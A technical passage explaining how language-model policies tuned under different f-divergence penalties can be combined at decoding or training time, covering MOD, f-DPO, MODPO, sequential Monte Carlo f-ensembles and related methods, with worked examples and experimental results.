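and this expectation is an average over responses drawn from π_ref. A developer can therefore sample N responses, compute their probabilities under every base policy, and search for the Z that makes the sample average equal one. In the three-response example under forward KL, 1,000 samples typically put the third response's probability within about 0.01 of the exact 0.521.

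Long responses are much harder. If a response is e^20 times more likely under a base policy than under the reference policy π_ref, it will appear about half a billion times less often in samples from π_ref. Forward KL is especially difficult because its optimum can depend on a single very rare response. In the earlier case where the optimum gives 90% to a once-in-a-billion response, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss that response, and the estimated policy would be the untuned reference policy. If the reward model had overrated the response, missing it might be better, but the estimate would still not be the forward-KL optimum.

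Sampling from the base policies can help, at least for the rescaled normalizer-free rule. Pick a base policy at random with probability w_i, generate a response from it, and accept the response with probability

score(y) / Σ w_i π_i(y).

With positive weights, this is never above one for the barrier functions in the earlier table, because their generalized means never exceed the ordinary average. The accepted responses follow the rescaled scores exactly, and the acceptance rate is S, which in the example is 55% under forward KL and 73% under reverse KL. MOD's scores can therefore define a sampling policy, and under reverse KL that policy is the exact optimum. The number of responses that must be drawn depends on how strongly the base policies conflict. Under reverse KL, S equals exp(−ℓ/β), where ℓ is the unavoidable loss from serving all the objectives with one policy. At a loss of 20β, the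 procedure would accept about one response in half a billion.

Chan and colleagues approximate rescaled means of language models more efficiently with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and concentrates on those that look likely to become good complete responses. For means that favor agreement between the models, they find that closer approximations to the target distribution also improve task performance. Their method does not estimate Z, so under forward KL it could provide the rescaled harmonic mean but not the exact rule at the intended β.

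## From whole responses to single tokens

The rules so far score complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so a practical method has to score a response from its beginning, or prefix. Under reverse KL, this takes little more than adding logits, but with the other divergences the best next token also depends on how probable the text so far is under each base policy.

### How MOD searches

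Shi and colleagues apply the normalizer-free rule to prefixes as if they were complete responses. If h is the text so far and s is a possible next token, the extended prefix gets the score

π_ref(h, s) · (f')⁻¹(Σ w_i f'(π_i(h, s)/π_ref(h, s))).

Here π_i(h, s) is a cumulative probability, the product of the conditional probabilities of s and all the tokens before it. The search extends the K best prefixes at each step:

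```
beams = [empty response]
finished = []
repeat until beams is empty:
    candidates = []
    for each h in beams:
        if h has ended or reached the length limit:
            move h to finished
        else, for each token s in the vocabulary:
            for each policy i:
                l_i = log π_i(h) + log π_i(s | h)
            add (h, s) to candidates with score(l_ref, l_1, ..., l_M)
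    beams = the K candidates with the highest scores
return the highest-scoring response in finished
```

With K = 1, this is greedy search, which takes the best next token at each step without backtracking. The paper's experiments used K = 1.

The theorem behind MOD covers only the highest-scoring response, which neither greedy nor beam search is guaranteed to find. Shi and colleagues expect greedy search to work "without much performance loss", but they also list worse performance from token-level decoding as a limitation.

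The cumulative probability of a few hundred tokens is usually too small for single-precision arithmetic, so software has to work with logarithms. Write ℓ_i for log π_i(h, s), LSE for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and softplus(x) for log(1 + exp(x)). With positive weights, the scores become:

| Divergence | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Σ w_i ℓ_i |
| Forward KL | −LSE(log w_i − ℓ_i) |
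| α-divergence | −(1/α) · LSE(log w_i − αℓ_i) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ℓ_ref − log(exp(a) − 1), where a = Σ w_i softplus(ℓ_ref − ℓ_i) |

Because π_ref cancels from the other scores, the software has to keep the reference policy in memory only for Jensen-Shannon.

Shi and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon rule with the reverse-KL rule in their code to avoid numerical problems, but the formula above makes this unnecessary. For large a, the last term equals a + log(1 − exp(−a)), which cannot overflow. If every ℓ_i is far above ℓ_ref, a may round to zero, and the forward-KL formula then gives almost exactly the same score.

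Their code for the α-divergences omits the factor 1/α. This doesn't affect greedy search, because the highest-scoring token stays the same, but sampling from these scores would give a distribution that is too flat, because the error raises every score to the power α. The printed code also doesn't specify whether its log-probabilities are cumulative or cover only the next token. The choice makes no difference for greedy search with reverse KL, but it can matter a lot for the other divergences.

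### How the weights drift

Under reverse KL, the score of an extended prefix splits into two factors:

Π π_i(h, s)^(w_i) = Π π_i(h)^(w_i) · Π π_i(s|h)^(w_i).

The factor for h is the same for every next token, so greedy search can ignore it and sum the models' current logits, weighted by the user's weights. Beam search still needs this factor to compare different prefixes.

The normalizer-free rules for forward KL and the α-divergences are power means, and there the prefix doesn't drop out. For a power mean of order p, the next-token ranking is the same as that of

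(Σ v_i π_i(s|h)^p)^(1/p), where v_i is proportional to w_i · π_i(h)^p.

The v_i are effective weights. They start at the user's weights and change with every token. If p is negative, the weight moves toward the policy that gives the prefix the lowest probability. The next table shows how far equal weights shift when one policy's log-probability for the prefix is 2 or 10 nats below the other's. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000 in probability.)

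| Rule | Order p | Weight of the lower policy against the higher, gap of 2 nats | Gap of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 to 7.4 | 1 to 22,000 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| Forward KL | −1 | 7.4 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

Even a small difference in the prefix's probability under the two models can change the output. Suppose π_1 gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while π_2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights and a prefix that is equally probable under both models, the geometric and harmonic means are both higher for B. If the prefix is less than about half as probable under π_1 as under π_2, the harmonic mean becomes higher for A, while the geometric mean stays higher for B regardless of the prefix's probabilities.

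The drift under forward KL partly corrects itself. Once the gap is large, the score depends almost entirely on the policy with the lowest cumulative probability. The search then picks tokens to which this policy assigns high probability, which often narrows the gap.

But the gap can also grow when the policies agree. Suppose both favor the same text, but π_1 gives each token probability 0.3 because it spreads the rest over other good wordings, while π_2 gives each token 0.8. After ten tokens, the effective weights are about 18,000 to 1 in favor of π_1. The output then depends almost entirely on the less certain policy, even though the text is not unlikely relative to the alternatives under either policy.

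This follows from the ceiling on the forward-KL link function. If π_2 already gives the text so far a much higher probability than the reference model does, its implied reward is close to the maximum, and the next token can hardly raise it further. The next token can still change π_1's implied reward if that policy's ratio is lower. Cumulative scoring therefore follows the whole-response rule even when the result is very different from what the user's chosen weights would suggest.

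The plain average, which is the rule for chi-squared when no probability is zero, drifts in the opposite direction. By Bayes' rule, its effective weight on each policy is the probability that the policy wrote the prefix. Sampling from the average of whole responses is the same as choosing one policy at random and letting it write the entire response. A user who asks for an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness would get a response from the helpful policy half the time and the harmless policy the other half.

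Jensen-Shannon has no fixed order, so its behavior depends on the cumulative ratios u_i = π_i(h, s)/π_ref(h, s). A small change in the log-probability under π_i changes the log of the score in proportion to an effective weight, w_i/(1 + u_i). The effective weights are close to the user's weights w_i, as under reverse KL, when all the ratios are far below one, and close to w_i/u_i, as under forward KL, when all are far above one. If the user's weights are equal, ratios of e^(−2) and e^(−12) give effective weights that differ by a factor of only 1.14, while ratios of e^12 and e^2, which are also 10 nats apart, give a factor of about 19,400.

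If one ratio is large and the other small, the reference policy also affects the score. With ratios of e^(−5) for π_1 and e^5 for π_2, the score is within about 10% of √(π_1 · π_ref), as if the reference policy had replaced π_2.

Shi and colleagues justify their substitution by calling Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL "inherently similar". The two are similar for text that the base policies make less likely than the reference policy does. But tuning raises the probability of well-rated responses, so a search for good responses will often reach text that the base policies make far more likely than the reference policy does. For such text, Jensen-Shannon is much closer to forward KL.

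### Applying the rule to each token separately

A simpler approach is to apply the exact rule to the next-token probabilities and ignore the cumulative ones:

π(s|h) = π_ref(s|h) · (f')⁻¹(Σ w_i f'(π_i(s|h)/π_ref(s|h)) − Z(h)).

The sum for Z(h) covers only the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens, so bisection finds Z(h) quickly. The result is a proper probability distribution to sample from, and the user's weights stay fixed. Negative weights also work, as they do for the exact rule on any finite list.

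However, this rule solves a separate problem at every token. It treats β f'(π_i(s|h)/π_ref(s|h)) as the reward for choosing s and penalizes the divergence between next-token distributions. Under reverse KL, the token rewards add up to the implied reward for the whole response, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the token penalties add up to the whole-response penalty on average over the policy's own responses. Neither is true for the other divergences.

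Suppose a base policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than the reference policy does. The ratio for the whole response is then 1.05^200, or about 17,000. The next table compares the reward implied by the whole-response ratio with the sum of the token rewards, both measured relative to a response with ratio 1.

| Divergence | From the whole response | Sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|
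| Reverse KL | 9.8β | 9.8β |
| Forward KL | 1.0β | 9.5β |

If training applied the forward-KL penalty to whole responses, as the exact rule assumes, the token rule overstates this reward almost tenfold. The token rule also removes most of the difference between forward and reverse KL, because their link functions are nearly equal near u = 1, where most next-token ratios may lie. A developer who chose forward KL because it strongly penalizes losing rare responses would keep that property only at tokens where the policies differ sharply.

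### Why a good prefix can have no good ending

Even under reverse KL, combining the models token by token doesn't reproduce the whole-response mixture. Suppose two equally weighted policies, π_1 and π_2, both start a response with "Well" with probability 0.55 and with "No" with probability 0.45. After "No", both write the same ending. After "Well", there are two possible endings. π_1 gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and π_2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

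The geometric mean scores "Well" at 0.55 as a prefix. But each complete response that begins with "Well" scores only 0.55 · √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.165, so the two together score 0.33. The response that begins with "No" keeps its score of 0.45. The procedures then give different results:

- Greedy search chooses "Well" and ends with a response that scores 0.165. With two beams, the search keeps "No" as well and finds the response that scores 0.45.
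- Token-by-token sampling begins with "Well" 55% of the time.
- Sampling from the whole-response mixture begins with "Well" 42% of the time, or 31% if the harmonic mean replaces the geometric mean.

In general, the geometric mixture of whole responses gives the next token a probability proportional to

Π π_i(s|h)^(w_i) · A(h, s), where A(h, s) = Σ_c Π π_i(c|h, s)^(w_i)

and c runs over all possible completions. The factor A measures how much the policies will agree on the rest of the response. It equals 1 only if they agree completely, and it is 0.6 after "Well". Token-by-token mixing sets A to 1 everywhere. In terms of rewards, it values each token as though every objective could later have its own best ending, when in fact all of them must share one.

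For every power mean of order below one, a prefix's score is at least the sum of its completions' scores, and the two are equal only if the policies agree on the completions. For the plain average, which has order one, they are always equal because averaging and adding can be done in either order, so its prefix scores are true probabilities.

Chan and colleagues show the effect with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They look for completions that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generate 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, then score each completion by the normalized token-by-token product and by the product of the whole-string probabilities. The token-by-token score gives relatively too much probability to "a great guy", because generic words such as "a" are likely after both prompts, and too little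 to "Carl Sagan".

As a check, they also compute how likely each completion is after "My favorite physicist and author is". This probability correlates at 0.958 with the whole-string score but only 0.090 with the token-by-token score. The test covers one pair of prompts, but the difference is very large and arises for the product, the combination that depends least on the prefix.

### Sampling whole responses with f-ensembles

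Chan and colleagues sample from whole-response combinations, which they call f-ensembles. For models p_1, …, p_K, an f-ensemble gives a string x the probability

F(p_1(x), …, p_K(x)) / S,

where S is the total of F over all strings. They write f for the combining function, but it has nothing to do with the f of an f-divergence, so it is F here. F can be any function that gives nonnegative scores with a finite, positive total.

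An f-ensemble divides by S outside F, so it can represent the exact rule for reverse KL, but only the rescaled normalizer-free rule for forward KL and the α-divergences. It can also represent the rescaled Jensen-Shannon rule if the reference policy is one of the K models.

The exact rule for the other divergences fits the definition only if Z is already known and included in F. The sampler could in principle help find Z, because it also gives an unbiased estimate of S. A developer could try different values of Z until the estimated total is one, but each value would require a new run and the estimates are noisy. Chan and colleagues do not try this.

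Their sequential Monte Carlo sampler keeps M partial responses, called particles. Each step has three parts:

1. The sampler scores every possible extension of a particle by applying F to the models' cumulative probabilities. For the normalizer-free rules, this is MOD's prefix score. The sampler draws the next token with probability proportional to these scores.
2. It multiplies the particle's weight by the total score of all the extensions divided by the score of the old prefix.
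3. If the weights have become too uneven, it replaces the particles with M random draws from them, chosen in proportion to their weights, and makes the weights equal.

The weights correct for disagreements between the policies that the prefix scores do not reflect. In the "Well" and "No" example, the sampler draws "Well" 55% of the time, but these particles lose 40% of their weight at the next token, where the policies disagree. This leaves 0.33 for "Well" and 0.45 for "No", the same as in the whole-response mixture. With enough particles, the weighted sample converges to the intended distribution.

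The correction comes only after the disagreement appears, so many particles may already have followed a poor opening. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) address this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* by training "twist functions", which estimate the expected future value of a partial response. For the geometric mixture, the ideal twist would be the factor A. Learning it takes further training, possibly for each choice of weights, which would give up some of the advantage of combining models at decoding time.

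### Experiments with f-ensembles

Chan and colleagues test four combining functions: the minimum, the product (an equally weighted geometric mean), the plain average and the maximum. They do not test the harmonic mean, which is the forward-KL case, but it lies between the product and the minimum. The minimum is the limit of the power means as the order goes to minus infinity.

The models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). Most experiments combine one model under two prompts, using ten particles and 100 problems per task. The measure is expected accuracy, the share of the particles' total weight on correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama, in percent.

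| Task | Better single prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Writing JSON to a given format | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

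Across the three models and five tasks, the minimum beats the better single prompt in 9 of 15 cases, the product in 8, the average in 4 and the maximum in 1. No combination helps with multiple-choice questions. The largest gain is for Phi-4 in mathematics, where the two prompts score 15.4% and 5.3% alone and their product scores 33.1%. For Qwen on the same task, the product scores 77.2%, below the better prompt's 84.8%. Chan and colleagues find that ensembles help mainly on problems where both prompts are partly successful.

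The average also provides a check on the sampler, because the average's true expected accuracy must equal the mean of the two prompts' accuracies. For Llama's database queries, this mean is 36.9%, but the sampler gives 39.3%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. For Phi-4 in mathematics, the mean is 10.4%, but the sampler gives 3.9%. With ten particles, the sampler can evidently sample from a distribution far from the intended one, so some of the smaller gains for the minimum and the product may also come from sampling error.

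On word sorting with Phi-4, sampling whole responses instead of sampling token by token raises the product's score from 26.2% to 28.5% and the minimum's from 26.6% to 29.0%, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. Most of the improvement comes within the first ten particles. Turning off particle replacement changes the minimum's score by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from the weights.

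An earlier study found a similar benefit when steering a single model. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to tasks such as writing code and designing molecules under constraints. Small open models outperformed models more than eight times larger, which the study attributes to approximating the intended distribution more closely.

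Whole-response sampling is slow. On the JSON task, a single Llama model takes 0.33 seconds per problem, token-by-token combination takes 1.93, and sequential Monte Carlo takes 4.62 with 10 particles and 19.54 with 75. Combining models with different tokenizers is much slower, taking between 76 and 155 seconds with 10 particles, because the sampler must work on bytes instead of tokens.

These experiments support whole-response sampling and combining functions that favor agreement, but they don't test reward recovery. They combine two prompts for the same model instead of policies tuned for different rewards under a common penalty, and they measure accuracy instead of a weighted reward. The tasks also have short answers that are either right or wrong. Chan and colleagues do not test open-ended dialogue, where helpfulness and harmlessness are most likely to conflict and where the base policies'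 cumulative probabilities can diverge further because responses are longer.

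## Training with the same mathematics: f-divergence preference optimization

To combine policies correctly, a developer must know which penalty each one was trained with. For penalties other than reverse KL, Shi and colleagues trained their base policies with f-DPO, a method from Wang and colleagues. f-DPO uses the same link function f' as the combination rule but does not need the normalizer. It can also train a single policy for a mixed reward, which is the main alternative to combining policies at decoding time.

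### From comparisons to a loss

Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Wang and colleagues write each reward as β f'(u) plus a constant for the prompt. Both responses have the same constant, so it cancels. Making the observed comparisons as likely as possible then means minimizing the average of

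−log σ(β f'(u(y_w)) − β f'(u(y_l))),

where u is the probability ratio of the policy in training to the reference policy. For reverse KL, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

Their Theorem 1 justifies the substitution. If f is a barrier function and π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, every reward in the Bradley-Terry model equals the implied reward of its best policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The proof uses complementary slackness, a standard condition in constrained optimization. This condition requires α(y) · π(y) = 0, where α(y) is the multiplier for the constraint π(y) ≥ 0. A barrier function keeps every π(y) positive, so every α(y) must be zero. Without a barrier, α(y) could remain in the loss as an unknown.

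The theorem also takes for granted that a best policy exists, which can fail under forward KL when there are infinitely many responses.

The choice of f affects how a policy learns a preference. Suppose people prefer one response to another nine times out of ten, and β = 0.1. The two link values must then differ by log(9)/0.1, or about 22. Under reverse KL, the preferred response's ratio of policy to reference probability must be 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times the rejected one's. Under forward KL, the policy can leave the preferred response at its reference probability and cut the rejected one to 1/23 of its own. Raising the preferred response's probability would contribute at most 1 of the required 22, because the forward-KL link function is bounded above. Forward-KL f-DPO therefore learns strong preferences mainly by making rejected responses less likely.

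Real data may determine the reward less precisely than the theorem suggests. If a dataset contains a single judgment for some pair, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the difference in link values grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. The implied reward then depends on when training stops and on how the network generalizes from other pairs.

### Why decoding needs the normalizer again

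f-DPO only ever converts probabilities into rewards. The network's softmax already makes the probabilities sum to one, so the loss can apply f' to them without knowing any constant. Decoding has to go the other way. It starts with averaged link values and must turn them into probabilities, and (f')⁻¹ gives different answers for different values of Z.

Differences between link values determine the relative probabilities of two responses only under reverse KL. In the three-response example under forward KL, the averaged link value of the third response exceeds that of the first by 1.286. With Z = 0, this difference makes the third response's probability ratio 2.3 times the first's, but with the correct Z it is 4.3 times.

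### Training for the mixed reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduce multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which extends DPO to several objectives. It needs comparisons for one objective, k, and reward estimates for the others. Under reverse KL, the best policy for the mixed reward satisfies β log u = Σ w_i R_i plus a constant. Writing Δ for the value at y_w minus the value at y_l, we can solve for the difference in reward k:

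ΔR_k = (β Δlog u − Σ_{i≠k} w_i ΔR_i) / w_k.

The MODPO loss is −log σ of the right-hand side. Minimizing it fits the policy to people's choices on objective k after accounting for the other objectives. When w_k = 1, the loss is the same as DPO's, and w_k can't be zero. If there are no comparisons for any objective, Zhou and colleagues add a dummy objective with random preferences, which doesn't affect the resulting policy.

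The reward estimates can come from a tuned policy. For their MODPO baseline, Shi and colleagues took the reward implied by one base policy and trained on comparisons for the other objective.

Training on both sets of comparisons at once with a weighted sum of the two DPO losses would be simpler. Zhou and colleagues include this method as a baseline, but it solves a different problem because it averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose one response's reward is 4 higher than another's on the first objective and 2 lower on the second. With equal weights, its mixed reward is 1 higher. The two preference probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and their average of 0.55 corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2.

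### An f-divergence version of MODPO

Shi and colleagues describe MODPO as applicable only to reverse KL. That is true of the published loss, but the argument behind it needs only a function that turns probability ratios into rewards, up to a constant. By Wang and colleagues' theorem, the link function of any barrier function does this. Replacing log u by f'(u) gives the loss

−log σ((β Δf'(u) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i ΔR_i) / w_k).

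This loss and the argument below are a derivation from the two papers' formulas, not a result taken from either paper.

For a given pair of responses, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that the expression inside σ equals ΔR_k. Multiplying by w_k and rearranging gives

β Δf'(u) = Σ w_i ΔR_i,

with the sum now covering every objective. If the data link all the responses through comparisons, β f'(u) must equal the mixed reward plus a constant. When base policies tuned with the same f and β are optimal for the individual rewards, ΔR_i = β Δf'(u_i), so

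f'(u(y)) = Σ w_i f'(u_i(y)) − Z.

Only one Z makes the probabilities sum to one, so the ideal minimizer is the exact combination rule. Training determines Z implicitly, because the network's output is always normalized.

We can check this with the three-response example under forward KL, with β = 1 and equal weights. The second base policy's implied reward is 3 higher for the third response than for the first. For the first base policy, the difference is −0.429. The exact rule gives a policy whose link values for these responses differ by 1.286, and (1.286 + 0.5 · 0.429)/0.5 = 3, as the loss requires.

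The derivation assumes accurate reward estimates, unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent the optimum. If these assumptions hold, training on whole responses also avoids an error introduced by combining models token by token. In the earlier example with the openings "Well" and "No", the reverse-KL version would learn to begin with "Well" 42% of the time, instead of the 55% that token-by-token combination gives.

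If every objective has a base policy, a new policy could learn their combination without any comparisons. One could generate pairs of responses and minimize the squared difference between Δf'(u) and Σ w_i Δf'(u_i). Under the exact rule, this difference is zero for every pair, and computing it again doesn't require Z. Zhou and colleagues cite good results from other groups that supervise language models with reward differences, but those results do not test this loss.

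### Training and decoding compared

The table compares the two approaches for three objectives and the 66 weightings from the opening example.

| | Combine f-DPO policies at decoding | Train with MODPO or its f-version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Comparisons for every objective | Comparisons for one objective, reward estimates for the others |
| Training runs | 3 | 66, plus any reward models |
| Models in memory during generation | 3, and sometimes the reference policy | 1 |
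| Sampling | MOD searches for one response; sampling needs a further method | Ordinary sampling |
| Suitable f | Barrier functions | Reverse KL as published; any barrier function in the derivation |

Zhou and colleagues report that training one MODPO model for safety alignment takes 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. For long-form question answering, MODPO takes 9.4 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning takes 34.0. Covering two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 requires 11 models, which for the safety task would take about 44 GPU-hours with MODPO and 152 with reinforcement learning. Training two base policies with DPO would take about 8 GPU-hours, since Zhou and colleagues consider MODPO's compute per model comparable to DPO's.

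These figures exclude the computation needed to generate text. Combining three models of the same size takes about three times as much computation per token as running one. Shi and colleagues do reduce the memory needed by storing the tuned models as low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a shared model. A developer who expects to use one weighting heavily may do better to train a model for it. Developers can also try many weightings at decoding time and then train a single model for the best one.

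Decoding also risks an error that training mostly avoids, because the developer may combine the base policies with a different f from the one used to train them. In the earlier three-response example, this mismatch lost more than half of the possible improvement.

This mistake appears only when the weights are mixed, so testing each base policy on its own can't detect it. With all the weight on one policy, every f gives back that policy exactly, because the rule applies f' and then its inverse. In the earlier nine-to-one preference example, if forward-KL training has cut the rejected response to 1/23 of its reference probability, reading the policy with the reverse-KL link function gives a reward difference of only 0.31, which corresponds to a 58% preference instead of 90%.

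In MODPO and its f-version, the loss fixes the f of the final policy, so decoding requires no separate choice of f. A mismatch can arise only if the reward estimates come from another tuned policy. Converting that policy's probabilities into rewards requires its own f and β, which needn't match those of the new policy.

### Methods with a penalty towards the reference

Several other methods train with f-divergences, but not all produce policies that fit the combination rule. Liu and colleagues classify the choice of divergence in DPO variants as a "constraint mechanism". The term describes f-DPO well, since f limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

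χPO, the method from Huang and colleagues, combines chi-squared with reverse KL. Its loss is the f-DPO loss with the link function u + log u, except that it clips reward differences to between −2R_max and 2R_max. If the true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, their differences never reach these limits, so clipping doesn't change the ideal policy. The combination rule can therefore use χPO policies with their own link function.

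Huang and colleagues also prove that for χPO to come within ε of a comparison policy's expected reward, the number of preference comparisons must grow roughly as C/ε², where C is the average of u over the comparison policy's responses. The first base policy in the three-response example has C = 1.45. A policy that gives 90% to a once-in-a-billion response has a C of about 800 million. For DPO, the corresponding requirement depends on the policy with the worst coverage, even if the comparison policy is well covered. The χPO guarantee applies to the trained policy's expected reward, not the accuracy of its implied reward for each response, so it does not automatically extend to a combination of several policies.

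Reinforcement learning with an f-divergence penalty also produces suitable base policies if the code applies the penalty correctly. Wang and colleagues test this with proximal policy optimization (PPO). One objective in their main text averages f(u) over responses from the policy being trained, but an f-divergence averages it over responses from the reference policy. As printed, the forward KL penalty would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. Their appendix gives the correct penalties for both directions of KL and for Jensen-Shannon.

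### Methods that match a target

Wang and colleagues contrast f-DPO with a 2023 method from Go and colleagues, which minimizes an f-divergence between the policy and a target distribution. The user has to specify the target, and the method has to estimate its normalizing constant. If the network can represent the target, every strictly convex f leads to the same policy, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The choice of f matters only when the network can't match the target exactly, because it then affects which errors the policy makes.

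The right combination rule therefore depends on the target, not on the f used to reach it. If each target is the reverse-KL optimum, proportional to π_ref · exp(R_i/β), the geometric mixture is correct even for policies trained with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon. A target that removes unacceptable responses, as in Kruszewski and colleagues, loses the information about how bad those responses were. The geometric mixture of several such targets is the reference policy restricted to responses that have nonzero probability under every target. If no such response exists, the mixture is undefined.

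### Methods that separate good responses from bad ones

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, use f-divergences to compare the distribution of preferred responses, p₊, with the distribution of rejected ones, p₋. They start from a standard formula that contains the Legendre transform f*:

D_f(p₊, p₋) = the maximum over functions T of E₊[T] − E₋[f*(T)].

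They set T = g(β log u), where g is an increasing function, and train the policy to maximize this expression. The policy enters only through log u, so f no longer defines a penalty on distance from the reference policy. They call the general method FDO and its KL version KLDO. They also show that two existing methods, BCO and KTO, estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation, respectively, in this way.

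The optimal T is f'(ρ), where ρ(y) = p₊(y)/p₋(y). According to their Theorem 4.3, the ideal policy for both KLDO and BCO is proportional to π_ref · ρ^(1/β). Two such policies therefore combine as a geometric mixture. This holds even though BCO estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence during training, so the Jensen-Shannon combination rule would be wrong for BCO policies. KTO's ideal policy removes every response with ρ below one. Because it depends only on whether ρ is above or below one, the strength of the preference can't be recovered from it.

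For the general method, the theorem's formula doesn't always give the policy that minimizes the loss. The loss scores responses separately instead of in pairs, so a constant added to log u doesn't cancel, and the policy can't choose that constant because its probabilities must sum to one. For example, if two responses are equally likely under π_ref, with p₊ = (0.8, 0.2), p₋ = (0.4, 0.6) and β = 1, the formula gives the first response a probability of 0.857, but minimizing the Jensen-Shannon loss gives 0.843. Adding an adjustable constant to the loss would remove the difference.

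Even the ideal policy doesn't encode the original reward. Suppose human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Let W(y) be the average probability that y wins. Then ρ = W/(1 − W), so the geometric mixture averages the log-odds of winning. These log-odds preserve each objective's ranking of responses but compress large reward differences. With π_ref = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and rewards of (0, 0, 10), the best response's log-odds exceed the others' by only 2.6, mainly because it is often compared with another copy of itself. Agnihotri and colleagues deliberately use average win probabilities as rewards, under a reverse-KL penalty, and averaging those rewards gives another objective.

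*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to numerical rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Its method, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses an f-divergence to separate those with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards. With the functions g that the paper recommends, the ideal update gives below-average responses zero probability. Repeating this update concentrates the policy on the highest-reward responses.

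This makes the ideal f-GRPO policy unsuitable for combination, whatever f it uses. Two such policies could each produce only the best response for their own reward, leaving no information about which response would be a good compromise, as in the earlier impossibility example. Real training stops before this limit, but the probabilities left on other responses then depend partly on how long it ran. The paper calls β log u the policy's implicit reward, so a developer could mistake it for the reward used in training.

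The same paper's hybrid method, f-HAL, adds the FDO loss on preference data to the f-GRPO loss. Its ideal policy depends on a density ratio that mixes both data sources, so responses with below-average rewards can keep some probability if they also appear among the preferred responses. A geometric mixture can combine such policies, but it optimizes an average of transformed density ratios, not the weighted sum of the original rewards.

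## What the experiments show

Almost all the experimental evidence for the non-KL combination rules comes from one paper, in which Shi and colleagues trained policies under four different penalties and combined them at decoding time in two settings. A limited search found no later test of a non-KL rule on policies tuned for different rewards; Chan and colleagues' f-ensemble experiments mostly combine prompts. Other experiments are still useful for showing how well f-DPO learns preferences and how the choice of penalty affects reinforcement learning.

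### The safety test

The reference policy in the main test was Alpaca-7B, an open model. Shi and colleagues took two sets of comparisons from BeaverTails-10K, a dataset of paired responses. One set marks the better response in each pair, and the other marks the safer one. They ran f-DPO on both sets under reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon, α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, which produced four pairs of base policies. Each pair then answered 200 prompts at a range of weightings, and two published reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

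The paper gives the results only as curves, with one plot for each penalty, showing how the two average scores change with the weights. MOD's curve generally lies above the curve for parameter averaging (also called rewarded soups), which averages the numbers inside the networks instead of their predictions. The reverse KL plot also includes MODPO, which performs slightly better than MOD.

Only the two α-divergence plots show results for a non-KL combination rule. The code combines the Jensen-Shannon policies with the weighted product, which is the KL rule. The Jensen-Shannon plot therefore shows that a rule that doesn't match the policies' regularizer can still do better than parameter averaging.

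### Scores for each divergence

The paper breaks down its numerical results by divergence only for HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated on several attributes. Shi and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and used f-DPO to train one policy each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training after three epochs to test MOD with imperfect base policies. The table gives the average score over five attributes (helpfulness, complexity, verbosity, correctness and coherence) with the three policies weighted equally.

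| Training penalty | Decoding rule | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single policy | Worst single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Geometric mean | 59.52 | 57.78 | 58.95 | 57.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Geometric mean | 59.41 | 57.59 | 58.48 | 57.58 |
| α = 0.3 | Power mean, order −0.3 | 56.02 | 54.43 | 57.19 | 54.56 |
| α = 0.5 | Power mean, order −0.5 | 56.39 | 51.71 | 56.85 | 54.42 |

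MOD beats parameter averaging in every row, but it doesn't always beat the single policies. It scored higher than all of them on all five attributes when the code used the geometric mean. When the code used a power mean, the policy tuned for helpfulness beat MOD on all five attributes at α = 0.3, and the policy tuned for complexity beat it on four at α = 0.5.

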